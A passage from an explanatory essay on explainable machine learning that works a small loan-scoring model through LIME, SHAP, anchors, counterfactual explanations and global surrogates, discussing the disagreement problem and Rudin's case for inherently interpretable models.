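# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a machine-learning model: explaining one prediction, explaining the whole model, and whether human acceptance is enough

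## Models, predictions and explanations

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Banks use these models to help decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them in diagnosis, and some courts consult them when deciding whether to grant bail. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for explaining them. Researchers disagree about when an explanation is good enough. It might have to be true of the model, the person who asked for it might have to understand it, or that person's acceptance might be enough.

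A machine-learning model is a function that turns facts about a case, called features, into a number or a verdict. For a loan, the features might include the applicant's income and debts. Developers choose the function's general form and collect past cases whose outcomes they know. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs closely fit those outcomes. According to *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024), developers usually hold back some of the cases to check that the function also works on data not used in training.

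A model's output for a single case is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. If a program labels a photograph "cat", that label is a prediction. Often the output is a score, and somebody has to turn it into a yes or a no by comparing it with a threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal when the answer affects a prison sentence or a course of treatment. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) proposes judging a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, by the real-world effects of the resulting decisions.

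### A small loan model

Suppose a lender asks every applicant three yes/no questions: whether they have a steady job (J), savings (S) and existing debt (D). A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. From its records of past loans the lender has obtained this function:

f = 0.2 + 0.5·J·S + 0.2·(1 − D)

The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Every applicant starts with 0.2, and having no debt adds another 0.2. A job and savings together add 0.5, but either alone adds nothing, because the function multiplies J by S and the product is 0 unless both are 1. Suppose also that all eight combinations of answers are equally common among applicants.

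| Steady job (J) | Savings (S) | Existing debt (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.7 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 0.4 | refuse (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0.4 | refuse (Ben) |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 | refuse |

Ana has a steady job, no savings and no debt. Her score is 0.2 + 0.5·1·0 + 0.2·1 = 0.4, and the lender refuses her. Ben has no job, no savings and no debt. His score is also 0.4, and the lender refuses him too.

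Even in a model this small, the score and the decision need different explanations. Debt lowers every applicant's score by 0.2 but never changes a decision, because people with both a job and savings clear the threshold with or without debt, and nobody else scores above 0.4. So Ana's lack of debt helps explain her score of 0.4 but makes no difference to her refusal. The decision also depends on the threshold, which is not part of the function. If the lender lowered it to 0.4, Ana, Ben and the debt-free applicants with savings but no job would get loans. Five of the eight combinations would pass instead of two, with every score unchanged.

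### Why people cannot read a large model

Anyone can check the lender's arithmetic by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, took something like this as the strictest sense of a transparent model, in which a person can contemplate the whole model at once and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation from input to prediction. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls such a model fathomable and distinguishes it from two weaker grades. An intelligible model is one that people can inspect, though not all at once, such as a long list of rules or a large collection of decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions. A merely tractable model consists of exact, computable operations, as every computer program does, but is neither fathomable nor intelligible. Zerilli puts deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers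 of multiplications and other transformations, in this last grade, along with human beings.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a readable model that a learning algorithm produced from records in Florida. The whole model is a short set of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

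Zerilli ties fathomability to two properties, a small number of features and linearity. In a linear model, a given change in one feature always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other features are. The loan function is not linear, because savings add 0.5 to the output for an applicant with a job and nothing for an applicant without one. It still passes Lipton's test, because a person can take in its eight rows. Linearity helps, but a person can understand a small enough model without it.

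It is unclear how small a model must be for a person to understand it. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an older edition of his textbook, Christoph Molnar doubts that anyone can really picture even a linear model with five features. The test remains in use despite this vagueness. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, applies it to ordinary decision trees by limiting their depth.

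The disagreement stops mattering once a model has many features, because nobody can read a table of every combination. Three yes/no features give eight combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. A reader can't safely consider the features one at a time either. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that in a nonlinear system, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. The product J·S is a small example, and a neural network contains a vast number of such dependencies, layered on one another.

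Current models are far larger. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years. The company published the parameters in July 2026, and according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), developers anywhere may download and run the model. Outsiders can therefore experiment on it, which is valuable, but publication does not move the model into a higher grade.

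The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher have argued that the complete list of a model's parameters counts as an explanation. The parameters and the input together entail the output, and on their view a deduction remains an explanation however long it gets, even if it becomes harder to understand. Páez rejects this because nobody can make sense of the connection between a network's parameters and the features that went into it, and because nobody can verify which parameters the network is using. The second reason looks weak for a model whose parameters are in a file that anyone can open. The first is much harder to answer. In the loan model, the list of parameters is practically the explanation already, but someone could have the whole list for Kimi K3 and still have no idea why it gave a particular reply.

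### One output or the whole model

Räz distinguishes what needs explaining from what explains it. According to Páez, what needs explaining in machine learning can be either a single prediction or the entire function that training produced. A local explanation accounts for the model's output for one input, such as the lender's score of 0.4 for Ana. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it has to handle, such as how the lender scores people in general.

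Information about the model as a whole can be useful to Ana even though she cares about her own application, and Räz calls the opposite view a misconception. People may ask only about an outcome, yet the best answer may draw on how the model produced it. For example, Ana's lack of savings led to her refusal only because the function rewards savings in people who have jobs, which is a fact about the function.

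Explanations also differ in how people obtain them. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly, as with the loan function or the three rules about arrest. If nobody can read the model, a separate method must provide a post hoc explanation after training, for instance by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. Rudin thinks post hoc explanations are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and wants developers to build interpretable models instead, but Lipton thinks a post hoc explanation can be informative even if it does not show how the model works.

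The boundary is not sharp. *Methods Overview*, a chapter from a later edition of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes/no outcome. Most people in the field consider it inherently interpretable, yet interpreting its parameters in terms of probabilities requires further arithmetic after training.

### Explanations for different people

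Whether a model is readable depends partly on who is trying to read it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks knowledge of the elements that would explain its behaviour. Rudin notes that the term "black box" covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. If the lender does not publish its formula, Ana faces the second kind of black box, even though the lender's own staff could work out her score by hand. The lender could help her by disclosing the formula, without any advance in explanation methods.

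What an explanation should include depends on who it is for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a model by their role, using a loan as one example. The developers want to understand the model so they can improve it. The clerk who types in Ana's answers has to know what each entry means and, as Zednik adds, which output to pass on. More senior staff, who decide what the lender does with a given score, want those decisions to be good. Ana may want to challenge the refusal or find out what she could change before she applies again. A financial regulator may want to check whether the system complies with the law.

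These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. With only three questions, that would not be hard. Ana could put a relative's money in her account for a week and truthfully report that the account has savings in it.

The roles are harder to assign in a hospital. A doctor enters the patient's data and acts on the model's advice, but the patient has the final say on treatment. Tomsett and colleagues say they debated which of the two is the decision-maker. In a bail hearing, the judge may both consult the model and make the decision. The decision affects the defendant, and if the case goes to appeal, the defence lawyers examine how it was reached.

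However, a role is only a rough guide to what somebody needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists conflate what people know with what they are trying to do. According to the paper, a physician has to reconcile the model's output with clinical expectations and also justify a recommendation to the patient. An explanation that helps with the first task might be useless for the second. Applicants' needs can also differ. Ana might be a statistician who would like to see the formula, while another applicant with the same answers might want a single plain sentence.

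Lipton, writing about European rules that were then expected to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". The lender could truthfully tell Ana that she scored 0.4 and needed 0.5, but it would tell Ben exactly the same thing, although his circumstances are different. It could tell her that she has no savings, which is also true of Ben. Or it could give her the formula and let her calculate the score herself. Ana might accept any of these explanations, while a regulator might find the same one worthless. What would the lender have to tell Ana for the explanation to be satisfactory, and who decides that it is?

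## Explaining a single prediction

The lender could explain why it refused Ana without giving her the formula, by describing how the model treats her and people like her. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations are four of the best-known methods for doing this, and the loan model is small enough to work through each by hand.

"People like her" needs a definition. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, supply an exact one. Choose a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, and choose a radius r. The neighbourhood of an input x is then every input within distance r of x. A simple description g is a local explanation of the model at x if it meets two conditions:

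error of g in the neighbourhood ≤ lowest error of any candidate + ε

complexity of g ≤ κ

The error measures how far g departs from the model. Whoever is doing the explaining has to choose the tolerance ε, the limit κ and r.

For the loan model, the natural distance is the number of answers on which two applicants differ. With r = 1, Ana's neighbourhood contains Ana (0.4) and three others: Ben, who differs from her only in having no job (0.4), an applicant who also has savings (0.9), and an applicant who also has debt (0.2). With r = 3, it contains all eight combinations, so the explanation is global.

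This definition fits LIME well but the other methods only loosely. SHAP draws on the whole population of applicants, and a counterfactual explanation is just one changed input. Both are local only in the sense that each concerns a single prediction.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only has to run the model and never looks inside it. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is usually linear and uses only a few features. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

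Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output, π(z) is the weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The width σ serves the same purpose as r, because a small σ gives distant copies almost no weight. The result describes how the score changes when the features change a little.

With only eight possible inputs, Ana's case needs no sampling. A linear fit to Ana and her three one-change neighbours is

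g = 0.4 + 0·J + 0.5·S − 0.2·D

It matches all four scores exactly. Near Ana, savings matter a great deal, debt matters somewhat and a job doesn't matter at all. But a fit to all eight applicants, with equal weights, is

g = 0.275 + 0.25·J + 0.25·S − 0.2·D

and now a job looks exactly as valuable as savings. LIME's weights also allow anything in between, for example if each changed answer halves an applicant's weight.

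| Applicants in the fit | Job | Savings | Debt | Fitted score for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and her one-change neighbours | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
| All eight, each change halving the weight | +0.17 | +0.33 | −0.2 | 0.46 |
| All eight, equal weights | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.2 | 0.525 |

The debt figure stays the same because debt lowers the model's output by 0.2 for every applicant. The other two figures change because having a job raises the output only for applicants with savings, and a wider neighbourhood contains more of those applicants.

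The bottom row also contains a mistake, because a score of 0.525 would have got Ana her loan. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.125 for every applicant, yet no linear function does better across all eight, so it passes the test of Fossemò and colleagues if the candidates are all linear. The best explanation of its kind can therefore still be wrong about the decision it is meant to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggested estimating the error and showing it to the user.

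In a larger model, the choice of neighbourhood can reverse the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines around the same point on a wavy curve of one variable. The line sloped up or down depending on how wide a range they used.

A ReLU network, in which each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, divides the input space into regions and applies a single linear rule in each. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) find the region that contains a given input and list the inequalities that define its borders, leaving out redundant ones. Within that region, the linear rule matches the network exactly. However, a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, so they explore only those near the input. A long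 list of inequalities also may not help a loan applicant much.

Despite these problems, LIME can reveal flaws that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. This explanation of a single post was enough to show that the classifier would be unreliable elsewhere.

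### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team members. The explanation starts from the average score, the best guess about an applicant before learning any of the answers, and shows how each answer moves that guess towards the actual score.

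The average score of the eight applicants is 0.425. Suppose that someone learns Ana's answers one at a time. Applicants with jobs average 0.55, so the news that she has a job raises the guess by 0.125. Applicants with a job and no savings average 0.3, so the news about her savings lowers it by 0.25. Her lack of debt then adds 0.1, and the guess arrives at 0.4. But if the news about savings comes first, it lowers the guess by only 0.125, to 0.3, and the job then adds nothing. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Job comes before savings in half of the orders, so the final contributions are:

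- job: (0.125 + 0)/2 = +0.0625
- no savings: (−0.25 − 0.125)/2 = −0.1875
- no debt: +0.1

They add up as they should: 0.425 + 0.0625 − 0.1875 + 0.1 = 0.4. For a model with n features, the general formula for the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |K|!·(n − |K| − 1)!/n! · [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)]

The sum runs over every set K of the other features. The term v(K) is the average score when the features in K are set to the applicant's values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in K come before i. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so programs usually estimate the sum. One method, KernelSHAP, does this with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

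Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions has three properties they considered desirable. Local accuracy means that the contributions add up to the model's output. The equal-weight fit above lacks this property, since it gives Ana 0.525. Missingness means that an absent feature has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall.

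The proof leaves open what v(K) should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several options, and Ana's attributions depend on the choice. If the lender compares her with one approved applicant who has a job, savings and no debt, instead of with the average applicant, her lack of savings accounts for −0.5 and everything else for zero. If the lender compares her with Ben, every contribution is zero, since they have the same score. When features are correlated, the result can also depend on whether v(K) uses realistic combinations of answers or mixes them freely. This would matter if most people with jobs also had savings, but in the loan example all eight combinations are equally common, so both methods give the same result.

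### Anchors

LIME doesn't show how far from the original input an explanation applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this by using if-then rules as explanations. An anchor is a rule that fits the input and is nearly always enough to fix the model's decision. Its coverage is the share of all cases that fit the rule, and its precision is the share of those cases in which the model makes the same decision as for the original input. The user sets a minimum precision, 0.95 in the paper's experiments, and the algorithm searches for the rule with the widest coverage that reaches it.

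The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. For Ana, this rule has a precision of 0.75, because the lender refuses six of the eight combinations. The search then tries adding each of her answers. "Has a job" lowers the precision to 0.5, "no debt" leaves it at 0.75, and "no savings" raises it to 1. So the anchor is "no savings, therefore refused", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. If the lender had set the minimum precision too low, at 0.75, the search would have stopped at the empty rule, and Ana's explanation would have been that the lender refuses most people.

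With more features, the program cannot check every case. It estimates precision from samples and uses most of them to compare the rules that are hardest to tell apart. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one borrower, the rule only had to include a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less. For another, with a score between 649 and 699, it also had to include the size of the loan. They noted that these anchors explain a complex model over only part of its inputs, and that borderline cases may need longer rules.

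### Counterfactual explanations

Ana may care less about the score than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter and colleagues proposed answering with the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different result. Their method looks for a changed input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

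With savings, Ana would have scored 0.9 and the lender would have approved her. No other single change would have worked, because without a job she would still have scored 0.4 and with debt she would have scored 0.2. Ben has no one-change counterfactual because he needs both a job and savings.

When the features are numbers, someone has to decide how to compare a change in one with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a slightly better than average result. They then looked for the smallest change that would have made the prediction exactly average. When they measured change by ordinary squared distance, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the exam score barely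 changed. When they divided each change by the feature's typical spread, the exam score fell to 34 and the grade average stayed at 3.1. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so a very large drop in grades had counted as a small change under the unscaled distance.

A counterfactual can be accurate and still be absurd as a reason. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), which is mainly about challenging decisions, gives the example of a model trained on German credit records. The model rejected an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a loan larger by 38. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. An applicant could reasonably object to a model like that.

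### Disagreement between methods

| Method | Question | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, one-change neighbours | How does the score change near her? | job 0, savings +0.5, debt −0.2 |
| SHAP | How did her score come to differ from the average? | job +0.0625, no savings −0.1875, no debt +0.1 |
| Anchor | Which of her answers are enough for a refusal? | no savings |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | savings, for a score of 0.9 |

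All four results are correct, and anyone can check them against the eight rows of the loan table. Yet Ana's job has zero weight in the LIME fit, counts in her favour in SHAP, and is absent from the anchor. Debt never changes the lender's decision, so it appears only in LIME and SHAP, which here explain her score rather than the decision.

Every method picks out Ana's savings, but the methods disagree about Ben. The fit to his one-change neighbours gives zero for both job and savings, since changing either alone would not help him. SHAP gives −0.0625 to each. Either "no job" or "no savings" can serve as his anchor, and his counterfactual requires him to change both. The lender must still decide what reason to give him, which in the United States is also a legal question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that lenders there must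 state the "principal reasons" for a refusal and may not leave any of them out.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) coined the term "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are different quantities. The data scientists worried when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

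Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about a network that classified news articles. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked on patches of the picture, but two methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Too little sampling is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because the researchers either took enough samples that more would have made little difference or took far more than is usually recommended.

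In a separate online study, they showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose a method because of its theory or because it was newer (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Matching intuition is a poor reason if the aim is to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was closer to the model.

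Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually a mistake, because different methods answer different questions. They want researchers to report the assumptions behind every attribution. Ana's table supports their argument, but some disagreements come from chance. LIME samples randomly, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore measured how much its LIME explanations varied with the random seed alone, before testing the effect of grouping numerical features into bands.

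Another recent paper, *GRANITE* (2026), traces disagreement between the methods to interactions between features and to features that depend on one another, and divides the inputs into regions where explanations match. In the loan model, it would make sense to split applicants by whether they have a job. Among those who do, savings always add 0.5 and debt always subtracts 0.2, so LIME gives the same figures at any width. SHAP starts from this group's average of 0.55 and gives Ana −0.25 for her lack of savings, which is half of 0.5 because half the group has savings. Her job is now part of the group's definition, so the methods no longer disagree.

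Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than it looks. *XALIGN* (2026) found that several methods gave similar patterns for loan duration and loan amount in German credit data, and treats this as a sign of a robust explanation, but not as proof that the pattern is correct. Methods can also share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP both test the model on artificial combinations of features, some of which would never occur, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to hide a biased model from both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This may produce a simpler model, but the developer has then built in some of the agreement.

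Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decisions. Using 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that made identical predictions and found that the attributions often differed, mostly between models of different types. A lender could replace its model without changing any decisions and still have to send out different explanations.

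### What the explanations leave out

All of these explanations are partial, mostly by design. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in their LIME paper that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is "the complete description of the model itself". A method designed to give short explanations must leave out part of what the model does.

None of Ana's four explanations shows that savings count only for people with jobs, which the loan model represents with the product J·S. The LIME fit has no term for a combination of features. SHAP includes the combination's effect but divides it between job and savings, and nobody can tell from the two numbers that there was a combination. The anchor covers only applicants without savings, so it gives no information about those who have them. The counterfactual describes one way for Ana to get approved, given that she has a job. It is also risky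 to draw conclusions from what a counterfactual omits. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of race from a counterfactual is not evidence that race played no part in the decision.

Each explanation also takes the function and the threshold as given, so none explains why past loans led the lender to a formula that rewards savings only in people with jobs. The explanations don't reliably show what the model would do with other inputs, either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for several common methods when the model can be arbitrarily complex.

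Whether an omission matters depends on what Ana does next. If she keeps her job and saves some money, the counterfactual gave her all the information she needed. If she saves the money but then leaves her job before reapplying, she will score 0.4 and the lender will refuse her again.

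## Explaining a whole model

The lender approves people who have both a job and savings, and refuses everyone else. If Ana had known this rule, she would not have left her job before reapplying. The rule is a global explanation, and it is correct for all eight combinations of answers.

Nobody could find such a rule by reading the parameters of a large neural network. Developers can instead build only models that people can read, fit a readable surrogate to the network over all its inputs, or work out what the network's parts do and how they interact.

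### What a global explanation is

A local explanation, as Fossemò and colleagues define it, becomes global when its neighbourhood contains every input the model has to handle. The limits on error and complexity still apply, but the error is now an average over all inputs, so it depends on how common each kind of input is.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, give a different definition. They look for a small set K of features that nearly settles the model's decision, and they measure its relevance as

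P[decision for x = decision for z]

Here x is a random input, and z is another random input that matches x on every feature in K. For the lender, this means picking a random applicant and another random applicant who gave the same answers to the questions in K, then checking whether both get the same decision.

If K is empty, the two applicants get the same decision with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. Matching them on debt doesn't change this. Matching them on savings raises the probability to 0.75, because two applicants without savings always get the same decision and two applicants with savings do so half the time. Matching them on job alone also gives 0.75, and matching them on both job and savings gives 1. "No savings" was a perfect anchor for Ana because it guarantees a refusal, but savings are a weaker global explanation because they don't determine the decision for people who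 have them.

Building K by adding the most useful feature at each step works for the loan model but can fail when features interact. Suppose the lender approved people who had either a job or savings but not both. No single answer would raise the probability above 0.5, so a step-by-step search would rank job and savings no higher than debt. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm can detect such combinations and needs only to run the model on inputs it selects. With high probability, it finds a set whose relevance is within a chosen margin of the best for that size. The guarantee assumes that features are statistically independent, which would be false if people with jobs were more likely to have savings.

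A set of features also explains little, because it leaves out how the model uses them. Job and savings would have a relevance of 1 even for a lender that refused everyone who had both and approved everyone else.

### Surrogates and fidelity

A global surrogate does give the direction. To build one, a developer runs the complex model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a simpler model to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. Fidelity measures how well the two models match. For decisions, it is usually the share of inputs on which they agree. For scores, a common measure is

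R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − average score)²

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than giving everyone the average score. Here are four candidates for the loan model.

| Surrogate | Decisions matched | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the average, 0.425 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Linear fit: 0.275 + 0.25·J + 0.25·S − 0.2·D | 6 of 8 | 0.73 |
| Job and savings: 0.8 and approve; otherwise 0.3 and refuse | 8 of 8 | 0.82 |
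| The lender's own formula | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The linear fit's fidelity of 75% is no higher than that of a surrogate that refuses everybody, and a fidelity figure means little without such a baseline. Fidelity also depends on who applies. The linear fit is wrong about Ana and about debt-free applicants who have savings but no job, so its fidelity would be far lower if most real applicants were like them.

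A global explanation is complete only for a particular question. The rule "approve if job and savings" reproduces every decision, so it fully explains who gets a loan. It doesn't explain why scores differ among the approved applicants (0.9 and 0.7) or among the refused ones (0.4 and 0.2), because those differences come entirely from debt. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, the rule omits the only factor that distinguishes one borrower from another.

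High fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate relies on the same factors as the model it imitates. Suppose a model approves only applicants who have both a job and savings, and they are also the only applicants who own cars. The rule "approve car owners" would then match every decision, even if the model had no information about cars. Rudin raised this objection to journalists' analysis of COMPAS, a secret risk score that some American courts use. The journalists had fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but their model might have attributed to race a complicated effect of age or criminal history.

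Surrogates can also be nonlinear. Fossemò and colleagues used logical rules with penalties to approximate neural networks that predicted people's preferences among recipes. The penalties show which ingredients count against a dish and by how much. They queried the networks on sampled recipes, so they didn't need the original training data. The search for rules became very slow as the data grew, so they first had to compress the features into fewer combinations. They reported the length of the rules as well as their fidelity, which is sensible because an unreadable surrogate has no advantage over the network.

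### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that a surrogate is either unnecessary or unreliable. If it always agrees with the model, the lender can use the surrogate and discard the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten. The lender could check whether the two agree about Ana, but they might still reach the same decision using different factors. Rudin concludes that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

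Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age, income and prior offences. The three-rule arrest model from Florida was about as accurate as COMPAS, which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Theory also makes a good readable model plausible, though it doesn't guarantee one. Many different functions usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

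Complexity also causes practical problems. A clerk who types in 130 answers will sometimes get one wrong, and nobody may notice the effect on the score. A judge who can't tell what a score already includes can't sensibly combine it with other facts about the defendant. Rudin therefore proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

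Lipton had already questioned whether supposedly readable models are always easier to understand. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to compete with a neural network, and its weights are hard to interpret if nobody can say what those inputs mean. He also warned that insisting on transparency could rule out systems that would do more good, for example in medicine. Rudin's first proposal partly answers this warning, because it forbids a black box only where a readable model performs as well. A lender with a few dozen columns of data seems to have no good reason not to try a readable model first. The case for readable models is much weaker for language, where none performs nearly as well as a large neural network.

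### A test for inherent explainability

Rudin's proposals require a way to decide which models count as interpretable. People often just name a type, such as regression or decision trees. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) object in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a regulator can't audit "we know it when we see it", and propose a testable criterion.

One way to explain a whole model is to start by drawing it as a graph, in which each node is an input or an operation and each arrow carries a value to the next operation. The person explaining the model then divides the graph into parts and annotates each part with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and recording what changes, but it must be of a kind that the intended audience accepts as adequate. Further annotations explain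 how the parts combine, ending with one that covers the whole model.

A full explanation needs both structural coverage, where annotations cover every node, and compositional coverage, where annotations explain every combination of nodes. To illustrate the second requirement, Merry and colleagues imagine a model with one part that computes a risk from age and another that computes a risk from blood pressure. Someone could fully understand both parts and still not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them.

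The loan model passes. One annotation could state that the product J·S adds 0.5 for people with both a job and savings and nothing for anyone else, with the four possible combinations of job and savings as evidence. A second could state that having no debt adds 0.2, a third that the lender adds both amounts to the 0.2 every applicant starts with, and a fourth would cover the threshold. Separate annotations for the value of a job and of savings would not be enough, because they would omit the product.

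A model's type doesn't determine whether it can be explained as a whole. In a linear regression with 10,000 features, annotating each feature is trivial, since each adds a fixed amount per unit. But the only obvious account of the whole model is that it adds up 10,000 things, which is unhelpful. If the features fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications, someone may be able to explain the groups and then combine them. Otherwise, the model probably can't be explained satisfactorily as a whole.

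Merry and colleagues applied the criterion to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's general practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. They wrote an annotation for each predictor, four more for groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, each extra year raises the risk by about 7 to 8%. Because the model multiplies age by diabetes status and by blood pressure, this figure is exact only for patients without diabetes whose blood pressure is average. The annotations about combinations have to explain how the effect of age differs for other patients.

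Merry and colleagues are pessimistic about dense neural networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, subsets of connections that could count as parts. But a search through that many candidates might still succeed if there is a good way to guide it, and researchers can also look for parts that are not subsets of the original connections. Merry and colleagues also call their criterion sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it might still be explainable.

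The criterion still relies on human judgement, because an audience must find the hypotheses understandable and the evidence adequate. Merry and colleagues count readers' acceptance of the PREDICT explanation as evidence that the framework works. But the audience judges many small claims that it can check, instead of relying on one general impression of the model. An explanation that meets the criterion shows only what the model does, and Merry and colleagues point out that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world.

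### Tracing one answer through a language model

Taking a network apart matters most for language models, because no readable alternative exists. Most are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Their attention layers move information between positions in the text, and their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Individual MLP neurons are poor units for explaining the network, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

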